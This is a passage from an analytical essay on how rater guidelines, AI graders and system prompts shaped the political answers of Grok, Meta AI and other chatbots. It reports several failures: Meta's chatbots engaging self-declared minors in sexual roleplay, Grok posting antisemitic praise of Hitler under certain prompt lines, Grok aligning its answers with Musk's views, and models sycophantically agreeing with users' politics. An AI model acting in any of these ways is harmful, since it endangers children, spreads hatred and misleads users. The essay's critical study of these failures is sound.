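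In Weng and colleagues' data, a real change of threshold altered several times as many verdicts as meaningless edits did, and almost all of those verdicts moved in the expected direction. This doesn't fit their conclusion that graders react about as strongly to meaningless edits as to meaningful ones. A company that wants an AI grader to be more lenient about political content can probably make it so by editing the rules.

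A company may also get changes it didn't want. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an AI annotator whose labels differed by 8 to 28 percentage points from those under other phrasings when researchers restructured the clauses in its instructions. Swapping words for synonyms made little difference. Where AI graders apply a rulebook, a company could therefore truthfully say it had changed no policy and still end up with different labels. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that edits to an AI grader's rules can change its labels and, as a result, the behaviour of the model trained on them.

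Even with AI graders, the written rules don't determine the whole result. For *Judging the Judges* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on health questions, with five AI graders applying the same written criteria. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The difference between the best and worst graders was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one.

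Training with several of the graders also made the model's answers much longer. With one grader, the average answer grew to 2,930 characters, while a lighter training method reached nearly the same score with 1,058. A preference for length is fairly harmless, but an AI grader with a political leaning could pass on that leaning in the same way, even under rules that never mention politics.

### Where a rule loses its force

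Human raters also weaken a rule when its wording is vague or when their own opinions affect how they apply it. One guide for the raters on OpenAI's Project Lily asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", according to Cox. Raters will differ over how much warmth is appropriate for a user who is angry about immigration. OpenAI also has them train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them for the sake of it. Sycophancy is especially hard to judge in politics, because a rater who shares the user's opinion can easily mistake agreement for accuracy.

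The Lily raters summarise the user's request before they grade, and they sometimes see an overview of that user's past ChatGPT use. Both should make it easier to tell a student preparing for a debate from a person looking for confirmation, but they don't address the rater's own views.

Changing the rules can also make the training data contradictory. When GlobalLogic allowed chatbots to repeat a user's slurs in 2025, Google's older labels presumably still penalised it. A developer that used both sets would be training its reward model on conflicting labels. The closest experimental evidence is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which reports that reward models tended to pick up irrelevant features such as text formatting when the training data mixed opposite preferences. Stating the intended preference for each pair helped to avoid this. Apple sent TransPerfect more than 70 updates in a year,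 so it would have needed to record which version of the rules each label followed.

Time pressure probably also leads raters to reward irrelevant features. A GlobalLogic rater in a hurry can see at once that an answer is confident and neatly arranged, but checking its figures on crime and immigration takes longer. Time pressure therefore weakens a rule about accuracy more than a rule about tone.

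Some raters hand the work to a chatbot. The companies that hire OpenAI's contractors forbid this, and one contractor told Cox that it was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". The people who check the contractors' work look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. These signs help catch a rater who pastes in a comment written by a chatbot, but they are much less useful when a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on that answer, because a click leaves no text to check.

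A chatbot that hasn't seen the guidelines can do more damage than a careless person, because its errors may all point the same way. Suppose one tutor in five lets a chatbot choose, and it always picks the qualified answer about racism over the flat yes. The share for the flat yes falls to 72 per cent, and the odds rise by a factor of only about 2.6, compared with 4.6 if those tutors choose at random instead. If the tutors pasted in the guidelines, the chatbot might follow them more closely than the tutors would.

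The rater who admitted to making random and deliberately bad choices doubted that they made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating the same prompts. Cox does not link this rater to OpenAI. The arithmetic supports the rater's view. If one tutor in 200 worked against the rule by choosing the flat yes only 10 per cent of the time, the odds would still rise 8.6 times instead of nine. A saboteur would matter more on a rare subject that only a handful of people grade.

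Companies can look for unreliable raters with golden questions, whose right answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that multiplies the reward gap by a number for each rater. The number is 1 for a rater who behaves as the formula assumes and 0 for one who chooses at random. In the "hard yes" example, having one tutor in five choose at random does as much damage as lowering every tutor's number to about 0.7.

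On political questions, such a test also catches tutors who understood the company's rule but disagreed with it. Dismissing the random fifth would return the share favouring the flat yes to 90 per cent. If xAI also dismissed most of the tutors who still preferred the qualified answer, the share might reach 99 per cent, and the odds of a flat yes would rise 99-fold instead of ninefold.

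## Who wrote and approved the instructions?

A company that screens out raters who disagree with its rules depends heavily on the people who wrote and approved those rules. Outsiders seldom know who those people were. Among the leaked documents, only Meta's Content Risk Standards came with a list of approvers, which gives only departments and one job title.

| Document | Issued by | Reported approvers | Known dates |
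|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Content Risk Standards | Meta | Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist | Revised August 2025; approval date unknown |
| xAI's onboarding document for tutors | xAI | None | Leaked February 2025 |
| Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines | Apple | None | Three versions, September 2024 to January 2025 |
| Apple's guidelines for TransPerfect | Apple | None | One version from 2024, one from March 2025 |
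| Rule against skipping prompts | Google, through GlobalLogic | None | December 2024 |
| Rule on repeating a user's slurs | GlobalLogic; Google's part unclear | None | April 2025 |
| Surge AI's safety guidance | Surge AI | None | Last updated July 2024 |
| Surge AI's list of websites | Surge AI | None; Anthropic said it had not known of the list | Found July 2025 |

"None" means that no report identifies an approver, not that nobody approved the rules. Apple and Google employ many lawyers and policy staff, and some of them may well have read the rules on harm. Meta's record of its approval has made it look worse than companies that may have reviewed their rules less carefully or not at all.

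No report mentions an outside reviewer for any of these documents. A paediatrician would have objected to Meta's rule allowing romantic talk with children, and an oncologist to its answer about treating cancer with healing crystals.

### Did Meta's approvers see the passages?

Reuters took the list of approvers from the document itself, according to its story in Global News. The list is good evidence because Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and is not known to have disputed the list. But being listed as an approver does not prove that someone read every line of a 200-page document.

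Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reports Meta's defence that the passages were erroneous notes and annotations, not the policy itself. The company said teams "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios" had produced hundreds of examples and notes separate from its policies. Horwitz told Hendrix that Meta's position was that the passages were a mistake and that its senior policy staff had never really intended to authorise them.

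Something like this could happen even at a careful company. Suppose Meta's lawyers approve a ban on sexualised roleplay with minors. A team then has to turn the ban into examples for contractors and decide whether a kiss or a compliment on someone's looks counts. The team could get this badly wrong, and senior staff might not notice the mistake among hundreds of entries.

The wording doesn't fit this explanation well, though. People still working through a hypothetical case tend to write down questions or alternatives, but Meta's staff wrote down decisions. For a flirtatious message from a high school student, they wrote one answer to accept and a slightly more explicit one to reject. After the answer to the eight-year-old, they explained why it was acceptable. Horwitz told Hendrix that this was not "a loose thought" about what the guidelines should be.

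Meta's treatment of the passage on race is also hard to reconcile with its account. Engadget places the permission to demean people for their race among the same notes, yet Meta told Reuters that it had not revised the other passages in question. If the document contained unapproved notes, Meta had good reason to suspect all of them. It was still revising the standards when Reuters published, so it may only have needed more time, but deleting an unauthorised permission to write racist paragraphs would not have taken long.

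If the approvers saw the passages about children, they failed at an easy task, because recognizing that rule as bad takes no expertise. If someone added the passages after the approval, contractors were working from text that no reviewer had seen, in a document that Meta's lawyers appeared to have backed. This would be more worrying for the rulebook as a whole, since someone could have added any other line the same way.

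A third possibility is that the approvers signed a very long document without reading all of it. This would explain both the list of approvers and Meta's claim that its senior staff never meant to allow such conversations. It seems the most likely of the three, but nothing published so far rules out the others.

The document's version history could settle most of this. Editing software commonly records who added a passage and when, and Meta could compare those dates with the date of the approval. The reviewers had access to any passage added before the approval, whether or not they read it. For passages added afterward, Meta could check whether anyone approved the document again. The reviewers' comments would also help. If a lawyer had corrected the wording of an entry, for example, that would be strong evidence that the lawyer had seen it.

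Meta would also have to show when contractors received each version. A note that stood for two days may not have affected any labels, but many supervisors would have had a chance to object to one that stood for a year. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, did not explain who had added the notes, according to The Verge's *Meta’s AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors*. In September 2025, Senator Markey asked the company how it added examples to the document and who approved them.

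### The New Mexico messages

A lawsuit has since made public some of what Meta's staff wrote to each other in early 2024, when the company released its companion chatbots. New Mexico had sued Meta in 2023 over dangers to children on its social networks, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, later also sought records about chatbots. Meta argued that chatbots had nothing to do with the case and that producing the records so late was "entirely infeasible". Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November 2025.

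Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal Meta emails and messages that became public in a court filing on 26 January 2026. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that a product creating romantic under-18 characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block adults from creating such characters, because "it sexualizes minors".

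Sinha and Davis were objecting to adults using underage characters for romance, whereas the passage in the Content Risk Standards concerned real children talking to a chatbot. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have agreed with their objection. In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing wrote that Zuckerberg believed adults should not be able to do this, and that he wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers.

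The summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 has a different emphasis. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to explain its approach through "general principles of choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". Adults may talk about sex with a chatbot if they like, so his wish to be "less restrictive than proposed" matters more. Without the proposal, though, nobody can tell which restrictions he rejected, or whether they protected teenagers or only inconvenienced adults.

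In March 2024 two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The exchange also included a reference to work on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, thought the approach to sexualised companions unwise. He feared that sexual interactions could become the main use teenagers made of them. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked in an email, adding that a backlash was inevitable. Public policy staff were among those who approved the Content Risk Standards. If they did so while he was in charge, people in his own field approved romantic talk with children although he had doubts about the whole enterprise. No date has been published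 for the approval or his email, so it is unclear which came first.

Meta had also dissolved its Responsible AI division in late 2023, according to Horwitz, shortly before Sinha and Davis exchanged their messages. That division might have examined such rules.

### How much do the messages prove about Zuckerberg?

Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg restricting explicit chatbots for younger users. Stone also complained on X that Reuters had contradicted its own story by writing in the headline that Zuckerberg blocked curbs.

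Zuckerberg could have forbidden explicit talk with younger teenagers and still refused to give their parents an off switch. But the evidence that he refused is thin, because it comes from an employee repeating what the AI group's leaders had said about his decision. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) published a warning from a reader with long experience of a large company that managers may invoke the boss to get what they want. The post accepted the point but added that Meta had still released the chatbots to teenagers, and that Zuckerberg is presumably responsible for that.

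Other accounts also describe Zuckerberg as impatient with caution. Two people told Horwitz that he had scolded managers for moving too slowly on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. According to Engadget, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that he had been angry with staff after a hacker conference in 2023 for being too cautious, and that Meta then loosened its limits, including on explicit roleplay. Meta denied to the Journal that he had resisted adding safeguards.

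These reports are not fully independent, because Horwitz worked for the Journal before he joined Reuters, and he told Hendrix that his project on chatbots and children had spanned both employers. He may have relied on the same sources at both. The meeting summary is therefore valuable as a written record from the time, even though someone else wrote it.

The messages concern which products Meta should build and for whom. They do not identify anyone who wrote or approved the Content Risk Standards, and a chief executive could want fewer restrictions without ever having seen a contractor's rulebook. But they do make Meta's claim of an error harder to accept where the rules covered teenagers. If staff were building romance chatbots for users under 18, contractors would have needed examples of romantic messages that were acceptable to send to a minor. The standards also drew the line between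 romance and explicit sex, which is close to Zuckerberg's position as described in the February message.

The entry about the eight-year-old, by contrast, could plausibly be an error. Nobody in the published messages suggests romance with a child of that age, and Meta's chatbots were officially for users aged 13 and over. A team may have applied a rule meant for teenagers to "a child" without thinking about how young a child can be.

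### Rules from the client, delivered by the vendor

xAI has never said who wrote the onboarding document for its tutors. Readers may assume that Elon Musk ordered the warning about "woke ideology", but an employee who wanted to please him could equally have written it unprompted.

xAI did name a culprit in a related case. In February 2025, the month of the leak, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, as Fortune (2025) reported. One engineer could plausibly do this alone, because a system prompt is short. An onboarding document is a less likely place for a solitary mistake. Managers use it to teach new staff, and every tutor who joins has to read it, so colleagues would have had many chances to notice an example that did not belong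 there.

There is better evidence for who wrote Apple's guidelines than for who approved them. 9to5Mac relays Politico's finding that Apple itself issued the March 2025 guidelines, so TransPerfect was passing them on. TransPerfect's president denied that any update had changed policy, but the document was a client's, and the president had a business reason to defend that client.

Apple also numbers the versions of at least one of its manuals. Search Engine Roundtable dates version 3.1 of the Preference Ranking Guidelines to 23 September 2024, version 3.2 to 11 November and version 3.3 to 27 January 2025, and saw no huge changes between them. Three versions in four months is far slower than the 70 or more updates a year that TransPerfect described, so most of those updates must have concerned other documents or been too small to get a new version number. If Apple keeps similar records for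 the guidelines that Politico saw, it could determine exactly when it removed the definition of intolerance and who asked for the change.

Of the rules given to Google's raters, only the one against skipping prompts has a clear origin. Techzine calls it an internal directive from Google. No report establishes whether Google wrote GlobalLogic's guidelines on slurs, approved them or only learned of them later. Raters receive both rules from the same employer and have to follow both, so where the rules came from matters mainly to outsiders who want to know whom to hold responsible.

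### What can a vendor change?

A vendor has little room to alter the answer that a client wants, but it recruits, trains and supervises the raters, and it can add its own explanations or examples. It can also change the labels without changing the client's text, for example by hiring raters in a single city or giving them too little time to check a figure.

Anthropic said it had not known about Surge's list of websites. This suggests that a vendor has the most freedom in work its client doesn't monitor. The lack of monitoring helps both sides when something goes wrong, because the client can say it never saw the document and the vendor can call it old or purely internal.

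Openly refusing a rule is much riskier for a vendor. In a study for SOMO, Silva argues that the big technology companies can set the terms of this work partly because they have so many vendors to choose from. A vendor that rejected a client's rule on vaccines or slurs could expect to lose the work to another vendor. Google's break with Scale AI, though unrelated to any rule, showed that even a large vendor can lose a major client.

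The same imbalance affects how a company responds to raters' objections. Suppose half of its raters think a rule about racism is slanted. A company that treats raters as a source of evidence, one of the roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, would learn something useful about the rule, while a company that only wants its own judgment applied at scale would conclude that it must retrain those raters.

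### How could a rater object?

Raters can complain to a supervisor, but they need some idea of what a rule is for to complain usefully. One GlobalLogic worker, who had been on five projects since spring 2024, said raters usually received as little information as possible. "We had no idea where it was going", she said of the work, in the text reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. She also said guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently.

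If she had wanted to challenge the rule on repeating slurs, she could have said that she disliked it, but not what damage it would do, because she didn't know whether Google used the labels for testing or for training. A supervisor who knew no more than she did couldn't have answered her.

Raters who felt uneasy about a task could quietly skip the prompt until Google withdrew that option. They now add a note instead to tell Google they are unqualified, but the note has no obvious place for them to say that an unqualified person should not be doing the task.

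Fortune (2025) reported in February on a complaint alleging that contract workers on Google's AI were illegally silenced over pay. American law gives employees the right to discuss their working conditions and act on them together, even without a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this right, can order an employer to change a policy or to reinstate a worker with back pay. It cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable, so an employer risks fairly little by silencing its staff.

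That right also doesn't fit objections to the rules well. The law is less likely to protect a rater who protests that Gemini will be biased, which is a complaint about the product, than one who protests about reading graphic violence all day, which is a complaint about working conditions. It generally doesn't cover independent contractors, as many raters on the online platforms are, and it doesn't cover Apple's raters in Barcelona. The protests by Google's contract raters in 2025 were about pay and conditions, according to HR Grapevine.

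Some raters have linked their working conditions to what chatbots tell the public. In May 2023 a contract worker for Appen, another data vendor, submitted a letter to Congress warning that the pace of the work would make Google's Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. The argument is shrewd because legislators who don't care about a rater's deadlines may care what a chatbot tells their constituents. It is also more convincing than a complaint about politics, because people don't have to share the rater's views to see that rushed workers make mistakes.

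xAI's tutors work directly for the developer, which should make it easier for them to reach the people in charge. Yet former employees told The Washington Post that the company had ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks of sexual material, and the engineer Devin Kim alleges in his lawsuit that it fired him for raising safety concerns. If both accounts are accurate, a tutor on an hourly wage had little prospect of changing the rule on "woke ideology" by complaining about it.

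Seniority did not guarantee influence at Meta either. Despite Clegg's doubts, teenagers could use the company's AI companions until January 2026, when Meta withdrew them pending a new version. The leak to Reuters led Meta to remove the passages about children in about two weeks. For contractors bound by confidentiality agreements, going to the press was the most effective way to object and the most likely to get them fired.

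## Did the instructions change what the chatbots said?

Nobody outside these companies can directly test whether the instructions changed what the chatbots said. A clean test would compare a chatbot trained with a leaked rule to an otherwise identical copy trained without it, but no leak included such a copy. A chatbot's answers also depend on the text it first learned from, its system prompt and its filters. Developers disclose only part of this, so an outsider who notices a change in the answers usually can't tell what caused it, as Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*.

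When Grok gives an answer that sounds like Elon Musk, its tutors may have had nothing to do with it. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in Grok's training. According to Czopek, the replies included false claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Snoswell notes that outsiders don't know whether xAI used any of this material. In a July statement quoted by Willison, xAI admitted that when Grok 4 was asked what it thought, it would search for what Musk or the company had said and align its answer with that.

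### Grok's slant over time

David Rozado tested 24 models on eleven political questionnaires, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reported that Grok came out left of centre, like most of the others. Rozado later gave newer models four questionnaires, and his *New results of state of the art LLMs* placed Grok 3 closer to the centre than its rivals. xAI released Grok 3 in the same month that its rules on "woke ideology" leaked, but the timing is equally consistent with an effect of the tutors' work and with a change in the training text.

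The New York Times examined the following months in more detail by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The answers that had moved right by 11 July 2025 were mostly about government and the economy. Most of those that had moved left were about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, FlowingData adds. xAI had given its tutors marked examples on discrimination, yet Grok still leaned left on that subject after months of their work.

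Several changes followed complaints by Musk. In June a user objected when Grok said that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the mid-May system prompt, but it named the left under the 6 July prompt, which called for politically incorrect answers.

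Another user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix that by morning. Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which matched Musk's own view (WBUR, 2025). Fine-tuning is a doubtful explanation for Grok's shift, though Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gives it as the most likely one. A single night leaves little time to collect labels and retrain a model, and the Times reproduced the wider shift by changing the prompts.

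The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these political instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This test comes closest to isolating the effect of Grok's training, and it suggests that the tutors' rules had not given the model a strong conservative slant by the summer of 2025. The rules may still have had some effect. Rozado had placed the first Grok slightly to the left of ChatGPT, so a later version level with ChatGPT may have moved to the right.

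The results also depend on the test. Brookings gave Grok the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 statements, and found that it had moved clearly to the right since Rozado's earlier tests. On a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, Grok came out as an "establishment liberal".

### Grok in 2026

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tests models in role-played scenarios and scores their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.81, but its scores varied so much that the average did not differ significantly from zero. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, an earlier comparison of four models, found that Grok 4 was the most likely to take extreme positions. Rewarding "a hard yes" could make a model do this, but so could instructions in its system prompt to be blunt.

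In June 2026 the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to several models and limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains that a reporter marked whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the shares:

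| Developer or model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context. This is reasonable, but Gemini gave both sides within 30 words almost every time.

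The Post gave every model the same short system prompt about length and style, so its figures for Grok probably reflect the model's training more than xAI's public prompt. Grok gave right-only answers far more often than any rival, whereas a year earlier the version without political instructions had resembled ChatGPT. xAI may have changed Grok's training in between, although the two newspapers used different questions and scoring. Such a change could have involved tutors, AI graders or the training text.

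Even so, Grok gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, three months after Musk called Grok 4.20 "BASED", according to Fox News. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok learned from the same text as other chatbots, or from their answers.

Grok also stood out on Swedish politics. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions connected with Sweden's 2026 election, scoring support as positive and opposition as negative. Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five models averaged +0.83. It scored +1.92 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, while the others averaged +0.79. Grok took the conservative side both times, opposing the first proposition and supporting the second, so a tendency to agree with any proposition can't explain the results.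 xAI's tutors are unlikely to have graded many answers about Swedish gender law, so if their labels contributed, the effect must have spread from other questions.

Timoneda's experiment comes closest to testing xAI's rules, because it varied the user's politics. Scripted users revealed their views in small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. An AI judge scored each position the chatbot took from 0 (most opposed to legal abortion) to 10 (most supportive). There were 50 conversations for each political identity and each version of Grok.

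In February 2026, Grok 3 mostly avoided taking a position until users pressed it a second time. When it did take one, it agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones (higher scores are more liberal). In July, Grok 4.3 no longer sided with strongly liberal users, scoring between 3.9 and 4.7 depending on the turn. It still sided with conservatives, averaging 3.6 with moderate ones and 0.8 with strong ones. Counting refusals as neutral would have hidden most of this change, since the average calculated that way fell only from 5.10 to 4.72.

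xAI's onboarding document told tutors that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms a user's bias. Grok 3 did so for both sides, and Grok 4.3 did so for one. Grok 4.3 also had trouble with the rule against giving merit to a side that has none. On climate change it scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user, but only 6.8 with strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright.

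xAI may have dropped these rules by 2026. If it kept them, something else outweighed them. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, and Timoneda cites research showing that models learn this from them. That explains Grok 3 well. It doesn't explain why Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with liberals, and Timoneda cautions that nobody can tell from outside whether xAI intended the change.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

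Grok's most notorious answers are poor evidence of its tutors' influence. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. xAI traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which brought old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

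xAI looked for the cause through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It identified three passages in the instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. On X, where some users were already posting hatred, the combination led Grok to join in.

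xAI described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. Musk blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. Both had a reason to prefer this explanation, because a company can delete a bad instruction in minutes, while a bad model casts doubt on all its work. But the sudden start supports them, because xAI reported no newly trained model that night. The end of the episode is less informative, because xAI took Grok offline and then replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July.

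Snoswell considered the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok's public prompt a likely key factor, but xAI blamed different passages. xAI removed that line after the posts and restored it on 15 July. In between, Grok's answers to the Times' questions moved sharply left and then back again, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative*. Whichever wording did more damage, both were in the instructions given to the finished chatbot.

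The tutors could still have contributed indirectly, because a prompt's effect depends on how the model was trained. A model trained more firmly against hatred might not have followed the same instructions. Researchers could check this by giving a rival company's model xAI's three passages and the same posts from X.

### Meta's chatbots and the rule on children

The Wall Street Journal tested Meta's chatbots before the public knew about the company's Content Risk Standards. Its reporters held hundreds of conversations over several months, according to the Journal's text in the AI Incident Database, and published their findings in April 2025. Meta AI and chatbots made by users engaged in sexual discussions, and sometimes escalated them, even with users who said they were underage. One chatbot, using the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena, engaged a user posing as a 14-year-old girl in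 a graphic sexual scenario.

Part of this behaviour matched Meta's written rules, which at some point before August 2025 allowed romantic or sensual conversations with a child. The sexual scenario broke those rules, because they forbade describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay. Meta later conceded that its enforcement had been inconsistent, which could explain the violation. The rules may also have been harder to enforce because they allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child but required it to stop before describing sex, and a model that has learned to continue a roleplay may not stop in time.

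Another explanation is that Meta gave different instructions elsewhere. According to 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio*, the looser limits that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wanted included an exemption for romantic roleplay from the ban on explicit content. If the exemption applied to teenagers' conversations, the chatbots may have done what Meta set them up to do, regardless of the contractors' rulebook. The published accounts don't make clear how widely the exemption applied.

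Meta called the tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", in a statement quoted by Information Age's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors*. The company has a point about frequency, because reporters who spend months looking for failures can show that they happen, but not how often ordinary teenagers encounter them. The defence is weaker where the chatbot escalated the conversation without being asked.

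After the Journal's inquiries, Meta stopped Meta AI from engaging in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors. This brought the assistant closer to following a ban already in Meta's standards, but the rulebook still permitted romantic talk until August. Meta could therefore change what its chatbot did without changing the contractors' rules.

A chatbot can also be stricter than its company's own documents, as Mother Jones found with Meta AI on sexual health.

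### Apple's unreleased chatbot

There is no comparable public record for Apple. The raters in Barcelona were grading an unreleased chatbot, so nobody outside the project could compare its answers about diversity programmes before and after the edits of March 2025. Testing a later product wouldn't show the effect of those edits, because its answers would also reflect whatever else Apple had changed by then.

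### The developers' own tests

Two developers, who can test models that outsiders never see, published detailed evaluations of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI grader checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

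OpenAI's older models had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The share among political answers could be much higher, because most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics. If only one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01 per cent of all answers would equal a tenth of the political ones.

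The Post found that 80 per cent of OpenAI's answers were purely left-leaning, which is hard to square with OpenAI's own finding of so little bias. OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's result. The Post tested a later model with very short answers, which may explain some of the difference. But OpenAI also wrote its test's definition of objectivity, the reference answers and the grader's instructions, and used its own model as the grader. Brookings complains that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the work.

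Anthropic published its test questions and grading instructions. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model scores well if it helps equally with both.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
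| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Grok's high score is consistent with the evidence that it leans right of its rivals, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one when a user asks for its own answer. The test also used only single requests, so it could not have detected the behaviour that Timoneda found over several turns.

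Meta's leaked standards tolerated answers that most other rulebooks would have rejected, but Llama 4 still had the highest refusal rate of the six models, at 9 per cent. Its low score for even-handedness is less certain, because the AI graders disagreed about Llama 4 more than about any other model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes passed polite, neutral replies that did not do what the user asked.

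Anthropic's evaluation has other limits. It mainly covers American politics, and Claude graded the main results. The company ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without them, so Claude's scores reflect both training and prompting.

Anthropic also published some of the written traits it has used to train Claude since early 2024, so Claude's answers can be compared with them, which is rarely possible with the leaked instructions. One trait is to discuss subjects such as abortion without taking sides. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Claude declined to take a position in 97 per cent of its answers to most users, but it took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users. None of the published traits calls for that exception, so even a developer that trains directly on a clear written rule can get behaviour it didn't ask for.

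### What experiments add

The fine-tuning experiments by Graham and colleagues and in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* avoid much of this confusion because the researchers chose the training data themselves. The experiments show that training on the kind of data raters produce can change a chatbot's political answers, but they don't show how large the change is in a commercial product.

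Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on "conservative principles". In Brookings' tests, Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question and rated the Democrats 20 out of 100 and the Republicans 70. But it may be a poor guide to the size of the effect, because it changed its answer on 42.5 per cent of the questions when asked again and sometimes garbled "strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

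But in the Post's test, Arya gave left-only answers half the time and right-only answers 3 per cent of the time. Gab may have changed the model between the tests. Or much of Arya's conservatism may have come from a system prompt, which the Post replaced with its own. Brookings attributes the conservatism to fine-tuning, but its quizzes could not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of a system prompt.

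The evidence that xAI's rules for tutors changed Grok's answers is limited to these experiments and a rightward trend that has several other possible causes. The evidence for Meta is somewhat stronger because its chatbots did the specific thing its rules allowed, though they might have flirted with teenagers without the rule. Either company could test its rule's effect by having one group of raters label a few thousand pairs of answers under the leaked rule and another group label the same pairs without it. It could then train two copies of the same model, one on each set of labels, and ask both the same questions.

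## What has been disclosed since, and should such instructions be public?

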